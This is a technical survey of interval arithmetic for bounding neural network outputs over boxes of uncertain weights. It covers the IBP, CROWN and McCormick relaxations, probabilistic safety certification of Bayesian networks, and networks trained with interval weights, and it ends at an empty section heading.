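# Interval bounds over neural network weights: certifying parameter changes and training

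## Bounding a network's output over a box of weights

A neural network computes its output by repeated multiplication and addition, using weights and biases learned in training. Most research that proves things about networks holds these numbers fixed and varies the input, for example to check whether a small change to an image can change its label. The opposite problem holds the input fixed and varies the weights. It matters because engineers round weights to save memory, faulty hardware flips their bits, owners retrain models on newer data, and anyone who tampers with the training data changes the weights indirectly.

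One simple way to describe such uncertainty is to give an interval for each weight and bias, such as 0.9 to 1.1 for the first weight and 0.4 to 0.6 for the second. The set of all networks whose parameters lie within these intervals is called a weight box (some papers say orthotope, hyperrectangle or interval domain). A box with nonzero width contains infinitely many networks, so we can't test them one at a time. But we can find a range that contains the output of every network in the box, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary evaluations. If the whole range is acceptable, the computation is a certificate, meaning a proof that every network in the box has an acceptable output.

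Most of the networks covered here are feed-forward, meaning they pass their input through layers in order. Each layer takes the previous layer's output z and computes Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. Hidden layers then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to each entry, replacing negative numbers with zero and leaving the rest unchanged. The last layer omits this step. Its outputs are scores, and a classifier picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single output is enough, and its sign determines the class.

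A method for proving properties of networks is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it proves every true one. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" only for methods that are both sound and complete, and "certification" for those that are sound but incomplete. Interval methods are certification methods, so any property they prove does hold, but a property they fail to prove may hold too. Researchers accept this limitation because complete methods require too much computation. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) points out that deciding whether one network with fixed weights gives a safe output for every input in a region is already NP-complete, and a weight box adds a dimension of uncertainty for every parameter.

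### The rule for one layer

Interval arithmetic replaces numbers with intervals and defines each operation so that the result contains every value the operation could produce. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. For multiplication, the ends that give the smallest and largest products depend on the signs. If a weight lies in [l, u] and an activation in [p, q], their product lies between the smallest and the largest of lp, lq, up and uq. These four products are enough because the product changes linearly with each factor when the other is fixed, so its extremes are always reached at the ends of the two intervals.

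Wicker and colleagues use this to bound each layer. For each connection into a neuron, they multiply each end of the weight interval by each end of the input interval, which gives four products. The neuron's lower bound is the sum of the smallest product from each connection plus the lower end of the bias interval, and its upper bound is the sum of the largest products plus the upper end. The ReLU never decreases as its argument grows, so applying it to the two bounds gives the interval after activation. Repeating this up to the last layer is called interval bound propagation, or IBP. If the network's input is also an interval, the result holds for every network in the box and every input in the region. A classifier then passes the test if the lower bound on the right class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score.

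The four-product rule is exact for a single layer but awkward to run. Computers are fast at multiplying whole matrices of ordinary numbers, and slow when they must pick a minimum and a maximum at every entry. Rump (1999), in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, got around this by writing an interval as a midpoint and a radius. A weight with midpoint a and radius α, times an activation with midpoint b and radius β, lies within

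|a|β + α|b| + αβ

of the product ab. The formula works equally well with matrices in place of numbers, so the whole layer reduces to ordinary matrix products. Nguyen (2010), in *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication*, counts four of them: two for the midpoint, once rounded down and once rounded up, and two for the radius. (Sound code has to allow for the computer's own rounding errors as well.) Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, apply Rump's rule layer by layer and put the cost at twice the ordinary price for additions and four times for multiplications. A full pass over a weight box thus costs at most about four ordinary passes.

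The midpoint-radius rule can give wider intervals than the exact product. In Nguyen's example, [0, 2] times [0, 4] is exactly [0, 8], but the rule gives [−4, 8], which is 1.5 times as wide. Rump proved that 1.5 is the worst case. The excess is much smaller for narrow intervals. If the two radii are fractions e and f of their midpoints, the result is at most 1 + ef/(e + f) times as wide as the exact one, or 1.05 times when both fractions are a tenth. Rump also found that this overestimation does not build up over a chain of operations. Nguyen's own variant cuts the worst case to 1.18 but needs nine matrix products. Nguyen also shows that four matrix products give the exact answer when one of the two factors is never negative, which is true of activations that have passed through a ReLU.

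### A worked example

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases. The first hidden neuron has weights (1, 0.5), the second has (−1, 1), and the output weights are 1 and −1. For the input (1, 2), these exact weights give hidden values of 2 and 1 and an output of 2 − 1 = 1, which is positive. We now apply the four-product rule with each of the six weights allowed to be off by up to 0.1, and then by up to 0.2.

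| | Exact weights | Every weight ±0.1 | Every weight ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | 2 | [1.7, 2.3] | [1.4, 2.6] |
| Second hidden neuron | 1 | [0.7, 1.3] | [0.4, 1.6] |
| First neuron times its output weight | 2 | [1.53, 2.53] | [1.12, 3.12] |
| Second neuron times its output weight | −1 | [−1.43, −0.63] | [−1.92, −0.32] |
| Output | 1 | [0.10, 1.90] | [−0.80, 2.80] |

With an uncertainty of 0.1, the output interval lies above zero, so every network in the box gives an output of the same sign and the prediction is certified. With an uncertainty of 0.2, the interval contains zero, so the prediction is not certified. For an uncertainty δ of about this size, the lower end of the interval is 1 − 9δ, so the prediction is certified as long as δ is below 1/9, or about 0.111.

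The failure at 0.2 is real. Hidden weights (0.8, 0.3) and (−0.8, 1.2) and output weights 0.8 and −1.2 all lie within the box, and they do give an output of −0.8. The bound is exact here because each weight appears only once in the calculation. *On the Exponentiation of Interval Matrices* (2009) gives the general principle that interval evaluation yields the true range when each variable occurs once in the expression, and generally gives too wide a range when a variable repeats.

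On the same network, Rump's rule gives [0.04, 1.96] at an uncertainty of 0.1. This interval is slightly wider but still positive, and the rule can certify a positive output up to an uncertainty of about 0.104 instead of 0.111. The rule takes less computation, and its bounds are only a little looser for weight boxes this narrow.

### Where the slack comes from

IBP's bounds are no longer exact for larger networks. Suppose the input is 1 and a first neuron a has a single weight between 0.9 and 1.1, so a lies in [0.9, 1.1]. Two neurons in the next layer read a with fixed weights 1.2 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is therefore 0.2a, which lies in [0.18, 0.22]. IBP gives the two neurons the intervals [1.08, 1.32] and [0.9, 1.1] and subtracts them as if they were independent. This gives [−0.02, 0.42], which fails to certify that the output is positive. The lower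 end combines 1.08, which requires a = 0.9, with 1.1, which requires a = 1.1, and no network in the box satisfies both.

Interval arithmetic has a standard weakness: it treats repeated occurrences of the same interval in a formula as different intervals, which can make the computed bounds too wide. *Interval Linear Algebra and Computational Complexity* (2016) explains this effect. In a network with several layers, every early weight occurs many times because all the neurons downstream depend on it. The same problem arises with fixed weights and uncertain inputs. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives an example of a small network in which one neuron's true range is [0.2, 1.4], but interval propagation gives [0.2, 1.7], which is 25% wider. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes how the excess from one layer enters the next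 and grows.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that the bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) loosen with both network depth and width, and that intervals on the early layers' weights contribute most to the width of the output interval. A designer who wants a certificate for a deep network can therefore allow less uncertainty in its first layers than in its last. When IBP is applied to training, the looseness also carries over from step to step, because each step starts from the previous step's weights.

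Computing the exact range is not an easy alternative. *On the Exponentiation of Interval Matrices* recalls that the tightest box around the square of an uncertain matrix can be found in polynomial time, but the tightest box around its cube cannot, unless P = NP. Some of the slack is easy to remove, though. Wicker and colleagues fold the property of interest into the last layer, so they bound the difference between two class scores directly instead of subtracting two separate intervals. In the small network above, this merges the weights 1.2 and 1 into a single weight of 0.2 and recovers the true range.

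A second kind of slack, unrelated to layers, appears when we consider many inputs at once, as when measuring accuracy. Take a model whose output is 0.05 + wx, with w anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1], and two test points, x = 1 and x = −1, both with a positive label. At either point the output ranges over [−0.05, 0.15], so neither can be certified. The certified accuracy, which is the share of test points that every network in the box provably classifies correctly, is therefore zero. But the model misclassifies the first point only if w is −0.05 or lower, and the second only if w is 0.05 or higher. No single w does both, so even the worst model in the box scores 50%.

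The per-point intervals in this example are exact, so a tighter way of propagating bounds would not help. The bound is loose because the calculation finds the worst weights for each point separately and then averages the errors, while the true worst case is the highest average error that a single choice of weights can produce. The result can therefore be too high but never too low. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) take this step explicitly in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* when they bound the damage an attacker can do over a test set, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take it when they bound a model's performance over a box. It keeps the bound sound and lets each point be handled separately. It does not weaken a guarantee about one particular prediction, but the certified accuracy over a whole dataset may be well below what any model in the box would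 score.

### Linear bounds and the McCormick envelope

Methods that keep more than two numbers per neuron can reduce the first kind of slack. The best known is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced for networks with fixed weights in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It starts from an interval for each neuron's value before activation and encloses the activation function between two straight lines over that interval. If the interval is [−1, 1], the ReLU of v lies between 0 and (v + 1)/2. If the interval is wholly positive, the ReLU leaves v unchanged and both lines equal v. CROWN then works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, until the output has a bound that is a linear function of the input. It substitutes numbers only at the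 end, after adding up contributions that pass through the same neuron, so the example above correctly reduces to 0.2a.

Uncertain weights complicate the choice of line. The coefficients that CROWN carries backwards are products of weights, so with a weight box they become intervals, and an interval that contains zero has no definite sign. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues extend the algorithm to use a neuron's constant bound when the sign of its coefficient is unclear, and otherwise proceed as before.

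Suppose the weights 1.2 and 1 in the example are also uncertain, by 0.05. The combined coefficient of a is then [0.10, 0.30], which is positive, and the output lies in [0.09, 0.33]. This certifies that the output is positive, whereas plain IBP gives roughly [−0.12, 0.52], which does not. If the uncertainty rises to 0.15, the coefficient becomes [−0.1, 0.5] and could have either sign. The bound can then use only the constant range of a, and the certificate fails. The failure is correct in this case, because some networks in the box do give a negative output.

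The gain requires more computing time. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, and n outputs, ordinary CROWN takes on the order of m²n³ operations, and according to Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues the version for weight boxes takes about four times as many. They also warn that linear bounds are not always better. For the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, these bounds can be orders of magnitude looser than the trivial bounds of 0 and 1.

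Another route goes forwards through the network, and for that one needs lines around a product of two unknowns. With fixed weights a layer is linear and all the curvature sits in the activation function. With uncertain weights, each weight times activation is a bilinear term, and a region bounded by such terms is not convex. The usual tool is the McCormick envelope, which dates from 1976. For a weight w in [l, u] and an activation z in [p, q], it consists of four inequalities:

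- wz ≥ lz + pw − lp
- wz ≥ uz + qw − uq
- wz ≤ uz + pw − up
- wz ≤ lz + qw − lq

Each inequality comes from multiplying two nonnegative quantities. Since w − l and z − p are both at least zero, so is their product, and expanding it gives the first line. The others follow in the same way from the remaining corners of the rectangle. The right-hand sides are linear because w and z appear only in separate terms, and they touch the true product along the edges of the rectangle.

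Wicker and colleagues use one lower and one upper inequality from this set to carry linear bounds through every layer. The resulting bounds are linear in the input and in the weights of each layer, so a weight that affects the output by several paths remains the same variable on all of them. In a test on a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, IBP certified a minimum probability of safe behaviour of 0.9739 in 136 seconds, and the linear method certified 0.9798 in 723 seconds. The linear method took about five times as long for a modest gain, but the network had only one hidden layer, which gives IBP's bounds little chance to become loose.

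The envelope is tighter when the intervals that go into it are narrower. Its largest error, in the middle of the rectangle, is a quarter of the product of the two widths. For the first output weight and hidden neuron of the worked example, this error is 0.03 when the uncertainty is 0.1 and 0.12 when it is 0.2, so doubling the uncertainty quadruples the error. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues use all four inequalities to relax exact optimization problems into easier ones, and they stress that the result depends on tight starting intervals. They compute those intervals with plain interval arithmetic, so IBP is still used inside the methods that improve on it.

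### Where the box comes from

These refinements tighten the bound for a given box but don't change the box's shape, which lets each parameter move independently of the others. That shape suits rounding well because each weight has its own limit on rounding error. In training, however, one change to the data moves many weights together, so a box around the results also includes combinations of weights that no dataset would produce. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues consider polytopes, which can express relations between parameters, and sets defined by mixed-integer constraints, which are even more precise. Both require solving optimization problems, whereas intervals need only arithmetic.

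The same arithmetic applies whatever the reason for the uncertainty, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trace the use of Rump's rule through work on Bayesian networks, explanations, control, quantization and continual learning. But a certificate covers only the networks inside the box, so it is useful only if the network eventually used is one of them. The first thing to check is therefore where the box comes from. An engineer may assume it, based on a known rounding step or a model of hardware faults. A designer may choose it and then force every later update to stay within it. It can also be computed by following training over every dataset an attacker could have supplied.

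## Bayesian networks: how much of the posterior is provably safe

Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. The designer chooses a prior distribution, which expresses what is plausible before any data arrive, and Bayes' rule combines it with the training data to give the posterior distribution. The wider a weight's posterior, the less certain its value is given the data (*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, 2025). The network's prediction is the average output of all the networks in the posterior, weighted by posterior probability. Software approximates this average by sampling a finite number of networks, such as 100 in the benchmark of *probly* (2026), a work on uncertainty-aware machine learning.

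The posterior usually gives each weight a Gaussian distribution. Because a Gaussian is unbounded, no finite box of weights contains every network, and a certificate for one box can't cover the whole model. But if every network in the box behaves acceptably, the box's posterior probability is a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior behaves acceptably. Certifying more boxes can raise this bound.

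### Probabilistic safety

Let T be a set of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel. Let S be a set of acceptable outputs, such as those in which the correct class has the highest score. Wicker and colleagues defined probabilistic safety in 2020 as

P_safe(T, S) = Prob( f_w(x) lies in S for every x in T ),

where f_w is the network with weights w, drawn from the posterior. Only the weights are random. A drawn network counts as safe only if it handles the whole of T, so an attacker may look at the network first and then choose the worst input. Other "probabilistic" verification work asks a different question. In *BaB-prob* (2025), for instance, the network is fixed, the input receives small Gaussian noise, and the verifier checks whether the prediction survives with a probability of at least 0.95.

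P_safe also differs from the robustness of the averaged prediction, which Wicker, Patane and colleagues call decision robustness in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023). Suppose the posterior consists of ten equally likely networks, and each misclassifies a different image in T. No network is safe, so P_safe is zero. But at least nine of the ten are right about any given image, so the averaged prediction may well be right everywhere. The averaged prediction can also be wrong when most of the networks are safe. If there are two classes, and 60% of the networks give the correct class a probability of 0.55 throughout T while the rest give it 0.05, then P_safe is 0.6, but the average probability of the correct class is only 0.35.

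A strict enough S narrows this gap. If safe networks must give the correct class a probability of at least 0.6, and P_safe is at least 0.9, then the average probability of the correct class over the posterior is at least 0.54. Otherwise, P_safe suits a system that deploys one sampled network, and decision robustness suits a system that averages the predictions of many.

### From safe boxes to a probability

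The safe weight set contains every weight vector whose network maps all of T into S, and P_safe is the posterior probability of this set. Nobody can compute the set exactly for a realistic network, but the posterior probability of any subset is a lower bound on P_safe.

To find such parts, the 2020 algorithm draws a weight vector from the posterior and puts a box around it that extends a fixed multiple of each weight's standard deviation to either side. It then propagates the box and the input set T through the network together, using IBP or linear bounds. If the output bounds lie inside S, every network in the box is safe and the algorithm keeps the box; otherwise it discards it. After a set number of draws, it adds up the posterior probability of the boxes it has kept.

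That probability is easy to compute when the posterior is Gaussian and treats the weights as independent. If weight j has mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j, and the box allows it the interval [l_j, u_j], then the box has probability

P(box) = ∏_j [ Φ((u_j − μ_j)/σ_j) − Φ((l_j − μ_j)/σ_j) ],

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Researchers call this the posterior mass of the box.

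In the six-weight network of the earlier worked example, the output stays positive as long as no weight is off by more than about 0.111. If each weight has an independent Gaussian posterior centered on its nominal value, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a box of ±0.1 covers two standard deviations on each side. The box holds 0.954⁶, or about 0.76, of the posterior, so P_safe is at least 0.76. Widening it to just under ±0.111 raises the bound to 0.85. The true value is above 0.999, because the output would have to fall about five of its own standard deviations to turn negative. Almost all of the 15% of the posterior outside the wider box therefore consists of safe networks.

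An upper bound on P_safe comes from weight boxes in which every network fails. Wicker and colleagues (2023) run an ordinary adversarial attack on the drawn network to find an input in T that is likely to cause failure, then bound the outputs for that input over the whole weight box. If these bounds lie entirely outside S, every network in the box fails on that input. The upper bound is one minus the total posterior mass of such boxes. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is the posterior mass of weights that the method has not classified.

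Adding up masses is valid only if the boxes don't overlap, since otherwise the sum counts the shared part twice. Inclusion–exclusion corrects for overlaps without cutting the boxes into disjoint pieces, which is awkward in many dimensions. It adds the masses of the boxes, subtracts those of all pairwise intersections, adds those of all triple intersections, and so on. Each intersection is again a box, so the formula above gives its mass. The number of terms grows quickly, but by Bonferroni's inequalities, stopping after a subtraction never overestimates the mass of the union, so both bounds on P_safe remain valid.

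### The difficulty of many weights

The mass formula has one factor below 1 for every weight, so the mass shrinks as the network grows. The table gives the mass of a box centred on the posterior mean, the position where a box of a given size contains the most mass. The last column is for a small image classifier with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which has 101,770 weights and biases.

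| Box extends to | 1 weight | 1,000 weights | 101,770 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 standard deviations | 0.95 | 6 × 10⁻²¹ | about 10⁻²⁰⁵⁸ |
| ±3 standard deviations | 0.997 | 0.07 | about 10⁻¹¹⁹ |
| ±4 standard deviations | 0.9999 | 0.94 | 0.002 |
| ±5 standard deviations | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.94 |

Using more boxes is impractical, because with 1,000 weights and boxes of two standard deviations, covering half of the posterior would take at least 8 × 10¹⁹ of them. Wider boxes can cover enough of the posterior, and the necessary width grows slowly with the number of weights, from two standard deviations for one weight to five for a hundred thousand. But IBP then has to certify a box two and a half times as wide in every dimension, in a network with many more paths along which its bounds can loosen.

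The position of the box also matters. The algorithm centres each box on a random draw from the posterior, and a draw of 1,000 weights always includes some that lie far from their means. A box that extends four standard deviations in each direction from such a draw contains 0.9% of the posterior probability on average, compared with 94% for a box of the same size centred on the mean.

Estimating P_safe by sampling avoids all this. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method that draws networks, analyses each with existing tools for fixed weights, and estimates the share that are robust, with a confidence level chosen in advance. If 500 independent draws all pass, P_safe is at least 0.994 with 95% confidence, or at least 0.959 if the allowed chance of error is one in a billion. These bounds do not depend on the number of weights.

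Wicker and colleagues object that bounds from sampling can fail, while theirs hold with certainty. This advantage seems small, because the quantity being bounded is itself a probability. Someone who accepts a 2% chance of drawing an unsafe network has little reason to reject an additional one-in-a-billion chance that the bound is wrong. But boxes, unlike samples, also give an explicit region of safe weights, so an engineer can check whether a network drawn later falls inside it.

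### First results and a correction

In the first experiments, in 2020, Wicker and colleagues trained the collision-avoidance network mentioned earlier, which had 512 hidden neurons, and several larger networks that recognised the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard set of small images. They reported non-trivial bounds even for networks with over a million weights.

*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) reports an error in the code behind these numbers. For each weight, the code merged the intervals from all the safe boxes and computed the probability of the merged set. It then multiplied these probabilities across weights. Suppose there are two weights and two safe boxes whose intervals don't overlap, and each interval has a probability of 0.3. The correct total is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The code gets 0.6 × 0.6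 = 0.36, because it also counts the untested combinations that take one weight from the first box and the other weight from the second. With 1,000 weights and two such boxes, the same mistake inflates the result by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁹.

Batten and colleagues asked two machine learning experts to read the code without telling them what to look for, and both found the same error. The method and its proof are sound, but the published probabilities are overestimates. The two collision-avoidance probabilities given earlier for IBP and linear bounds are among them, so they can't serve as certificates. The difference in running time is still valid.

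The 2023 paper reports a much larger study of collision avoidance, with 40 networks of 125 hidden neurons and 1.8 million input regions that together cover the whole input space. It lists 74% of the regions as certified safe (P_safe above 0.98) and 21% as certified unsafe (P_safe below 0.05), after 61 hours of computation. These results are hard to reconcile with the stated settings of five boxes of 2.5 standard deviations per region. Each network has four inputs and five outputs, which gives it 1,255 weights and biases. By the paper's own mass formula, a box of that size holds at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ of the posterior, so five hold less than a millionth. Lower bounds above 0.98 would need far wider boxes or a different calculation.

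The same paper bounds the averaged prediction by multiplying the mass of each box by the worst output in it. Weights outside the boxes count as giving the correct class zero probability. If the boxes hold 0.9 of the posterior and every network in them gives the correct class at least 0.7, the average is at least 0.63. For a convolutional network with 471,000 parameters, the paper reports certified predictions on 53.8% of 250 images from a two-class set of German traffic signs, under pixel changes of up to 2/255. It used three boxes of three standard deviations, so the objection about mass applies here too.

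Even if the certificates are correct, obtaining them reduced accuracy. They required a form of training from *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), which penalises worst-case errors around each training input. Accuracy with this training was 72%. Ordinary training reached 98%, but the certification method then certified none of the images tested.

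Some of the 2023 results use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an alternative way of fitting a Bayesian network that produces a finite list of networks and uses it as the posterior. These results don't depend on the mass of boxes. Each network has a known probability and its box shrinks to a point, so P_safe is the share of the list that passes ordinary verification. Certification took 0.073 seconds per region, compared with 0.544 seconds for the Gaussian posterior.

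### Growing the boxes

Batten and colleagues also improved the search. The 2020 algorithm uses one box size throughout. If that size is too large, every box fails the test, and if it is too small, the boxes contain almost no posterior probability. Batten and colleagues' method, Pure Iterative Expansion, starts with a small box around each draw, widens it in equal steps until the test fails, and keeps the last box that passed. Given the same draws and the same starting size, its bound can't be worse than the 2020 algorithm's.

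Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion also makes the boxes lopsided. It computes how the margin between the correct class and a rival changes with each weight, then extends the box further in the direction that increases the margin. If the weight has no effect, as when it feeds an inactive ReLU, the box extends further in both directions. The gradient is only informative near the sampled weights, but the bound test still checks every box, so a misleading gradient can't make the certificate false. Computing the gradients added at most 3.3% to the running time.

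The table shows the average certified P_safe on MNIST. All three methods used the same number of bound computations per image. The original method was run with the corrected code, and its box size was tuned by search. The weight counts follow from the layer sizes.

| Hidden layers | Weights and biases | Typical standard deviation | Pixel change ε | Fixed boxes | Expansion | Gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
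| 1 × 128 | 101,770 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| 1 × 512 | 407,050 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 × 256 | 269,322 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 × 1024 | 1,863,690 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 × 50 | 42,310 | 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| 2 × 150 | 141,910 | 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |

Expansion more than doubles the bound for the networks with one hidden layer but barely raises it for the 2 × 256 network. No method works on the network with nearly two million weights. On colour photographs from CIFAR10, the guided version raised the average from 22.0% to 35.6%. Only the last three layers of that network were Bayesian, and the pixels were not changed.

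The averages hide how extreme the individual bounds are. For the network with one layer of 256 neurons, 89% of the correctly classified images had a certified P_safe either above 99.9% or below 0.1%. This follows from the mass formula. With about 200,000 weights, a box extending four standard deviations either side of the mean holds a few millionths of the posterior, while one extending five holds 89%. An image whose box stops growing just short of the critical width therefore gets a bound close to zero. On one CIFAR10 image, gradient guidance alone raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%.

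For most networks, a gap remains between the certified values and estimates from sampled networks. Batten and colleagues attribute the difficulty of scaling to two effects that reinforce each other. More weights require certifying one very large box instead of many small ones, and a larger network makes the bounds on that box looser. They recommend replacing bound propagation with tighter verification methods, which would take more computation per box.

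### Averaging one layer at a time

Someone who needs only the averaged prediction can do without weight boxes. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, average out the random weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. Let z be the activations of the last hidden layer, W_K the random weights that read them, and h either the softmax or, for regression, no change at all. Leaving out the biases, they define

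V_K(z) = E[ h(W_K z) ] and V_{k−1}(z) = E[ V_k(ReLU(W_{k−1} z)) ],

where E is the average over the weights of that one layer. Each V_k is an ordinary function with no randomness left in it, and V_0(x) is the network's averaged prediction for the input x. The recursion requires the weights of different layers to be independent, which most variational methods assume anyway.

These functions are too complicated to compute exactly, so Adams and colleagues bound each one above and below by piecewise linear functions and pass those bounds back to the previous layer. This is practical with Gaussian weights because a weighted sum of them is also Gaussian, so the average after a ReLU has an explicit formula. If a neuron's value before activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ, that average is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. With μ =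 0 and σ = 1, it is 0.40. A weight box that lets the same neuron vary by three standard deviations gives the interval [0, 3] after the ReLU, and the next layer's bound has to hold for the worst value in that interval.

In a comparison by Adams and colleagues, BNN-DP gave much tighter bounds than a method by Berrada and colleagues, which cuts off each weight's Gaussian at a few standard deviations and takes the worst case over what is left. On a robot-arm dataset, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, BNN-DP confined the average output to a range 0.07 wide. The other method, with a cut-off at three standard deviations, gave a range 10.8 wide. Because of the dimension problem, that cut-off also discards most of the posterior, keeping only 0.1% for two layers of 48 neurons.

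For a network with three layers of 256 neurons, BNN-DP's range on the robot-arm data was 69 wide, which is useless, though the rival method's was in the millions. On MNIST, the average pixel change it could certify fell from 0.015 for one layer of 64 neurons to 0.003 for three. BNN-DP also doesn't bound P_safe, so it doesn't show how likely a single drawn network is to be unsafe.

### Combining certified models

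*Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026) extends probabilistic safety to models that several parties train together. In one-shot federated learning, each client fits its own Bayesian network, and a server combines weights drawn from the clients' posteriors in a single round. The paper points out that the clients' certificates don't carry over to the combined model, because combining the weights changes their distribution.

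The average of two safe weight settings can be unsafe. For example, consider a network with two weights that outputs ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁)) and is safe if its output is at most 1. The weights (4, 0.2) and (0.2, 4) both give 0.8 and are safe, but their average, (2.1, 2.1), gives 4.41 and is unsafe.

The paper's remedy is to pass the clients' certified safe regions through the actual combination rule, check the result, and count probability only for combinations that pass. Its experiments show that accuracy and certifiable safety don't necessarily rise together, so a team that picks the most accurate way of combining models may lose certified safety.

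### When the posterior is an approximation

All these certificates apply to the distribution that the software uses, which is almost never the true posterior, because the true posterior of a neural network is intractable. *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes variational inference as replacing the true posterior with a simpler distribution, adjusted to be as close to it as possible. This simpler distribution usually treats all weights as independent Gaussians, as the *probly* benchmark still does in 2026.

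A certified P_safe of 0.98 therefore holds for the approximation. This is what matters for a system that draws its networks from the approximation, since those are the networks that will run. It doesn't mean that, given the data, the right network has a 98% probability of being safe. If the approximation and the true posterior differ by at most d in the probability of any event, the bound under the true posterior is 0.98 − d, but d is unknown. Variational training improves the fit without showing how far the approximation still is from the posterior, because that distance depends on the overall probability of the data under the model, which is as intractable as the posterior itself.

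A high certified probability also means less when the approximate posterior is narrow. In the MNIST networks from 2020, the standard deviations are around 10⁻⁵, so a box of five standard deviations allows each weight to move by only 0.00005. Such a model is close to an ordinary network with fixed weights, and certifying it requires little more than certifying its mean. The *probly* benchmark starts training on CIFAR-10 from a standard deviation of 0.01, a thousand times wider. A designer can thus raise the certified probability either by making the network more robust or by fitting a posterior that is narrower than the data justify. To tell which has happened, a reader needs the posterior's standard deviations as well as the certified probability.

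## Networks trained with interval weights to express uncertainty

Intervals can also represent uncertainty about a network's weights without using probabilities. Training learns both ends of each weight's interval, and every prediction is a range, which IBP computes as before. This range should be wide wherever the network is likely to be wrong, whereas for a certificate a narrower output range is always better.

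### Fuzzy regression

*A Neural Network with Interval Weights* (Ishibuchi, Okada and Tanaka, 1992) proposed such a network for fuzzy regression, which predicts vague quantities such as "about 5" instead of exact numbers. The simplest related model is interval regression, which Ishibuchi and Nii describe in *Fuzzy Neural Networks Techniques* as a linear model with intervals for coefficients. Linear programming finds the coefficient intervals that minimise the total width of the predictions while keeping every observed value inside its predicted range.

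Straight bands fit curved data badly, so the network version replaces the linear model. Given a target interval [y_L, y_U] and an output interval [o_L, o_U], training reduces

(y_L − o_L)²/2 + (y_U − o_U)²/2

by gradient descent, while keeping the lower end of each weight interval below its upper end. One could instead train two ordinary networks, one for each bound. But in an example by Ishibuchi and Nii the two curves cross, so the lower bound exceeds the upper bound for some inputs. Interval weights rule this out.

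Engineers still use interval weights to express uncertainty. *Neural network model for imprecise regression with interval dependent variables* (2022) fits bands to interval data for civil engineering, where extreme values matter most. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) applies interval and fuzzy networks to models of how materials respond to loads.

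### Intervals around a trained network

Oala, Heiss and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Neural Networks*, added intervals to a network that someone had already trained. They put an interval around each of its weights and train only the ends, which must always enclose the original weight. The network's own prediction therefore always lies inside the output range. For a true value y and an output range [L, U], the loss is

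max(y − U, 0)² + max(L − y, 0)² + β(U − L).

The squared terms are zero when the range contains y, and otherwise grow with the distance from y to the nearer end. The last term penalises width, since without it the range could grow to contain every target. A larger β gives narrower ranges that miss more targets. Suppose the network predicts 0.50 for an input whose true value is always 0.60, and β is 0.02. The best range is then [0.50, 0.59], because extending it to 0.60 would increase the width penalty by more than it would reduce the squared term. The target can therefore lie just outside the range even after perfect training.

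IBP's loose bounds do less harm here than in a certificate, because training adjusts the output range regardless of what made it wide. For the same reason, the learned weight intervals are only settings that produce useful output ranges and don't represent the set of plausible weights.

Oala and colleagues tested the method on a network that repaired computed tomography (CT) scans reconstructed from incomplete measurements. They used 2,580 images from ten patients and kept one patient's images for testing. The ranges contained 76% of the true pixel values, compared with 89% on an artificial deblurring task.

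They also measured how closely the width of the range follows the size of the error, by dividing the correlation between the two by the mean squared error. The interval network scored 2211, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, scored 2170. Scores varied by more than 400 between training runs, so the two methods are tied. However, dropout used 128 passes per image, while the interval network needs the equivalent of about two. A network trained to output its own variance scored only 190, largely because its mean squared error was nine times higher.

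When the prediction lies near one end of its range, the true value is also more likely to lie towards the other end. This was true for 57% to 72% of the CT pixels considered, and more often when the range was more lopsided around the prediction. A follow-up by Oala, Heiß and colleagues (2021), *Detecting failure modes in image reconstructions with interval neural network uncertainty*, reports that the intervals detected three kinds of failure better than both rival methods: ordinary reconstruction errors, errors from deliberately perturbed inputs, and artifacts of a kind absent from the training data.

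### Credal sets for classification

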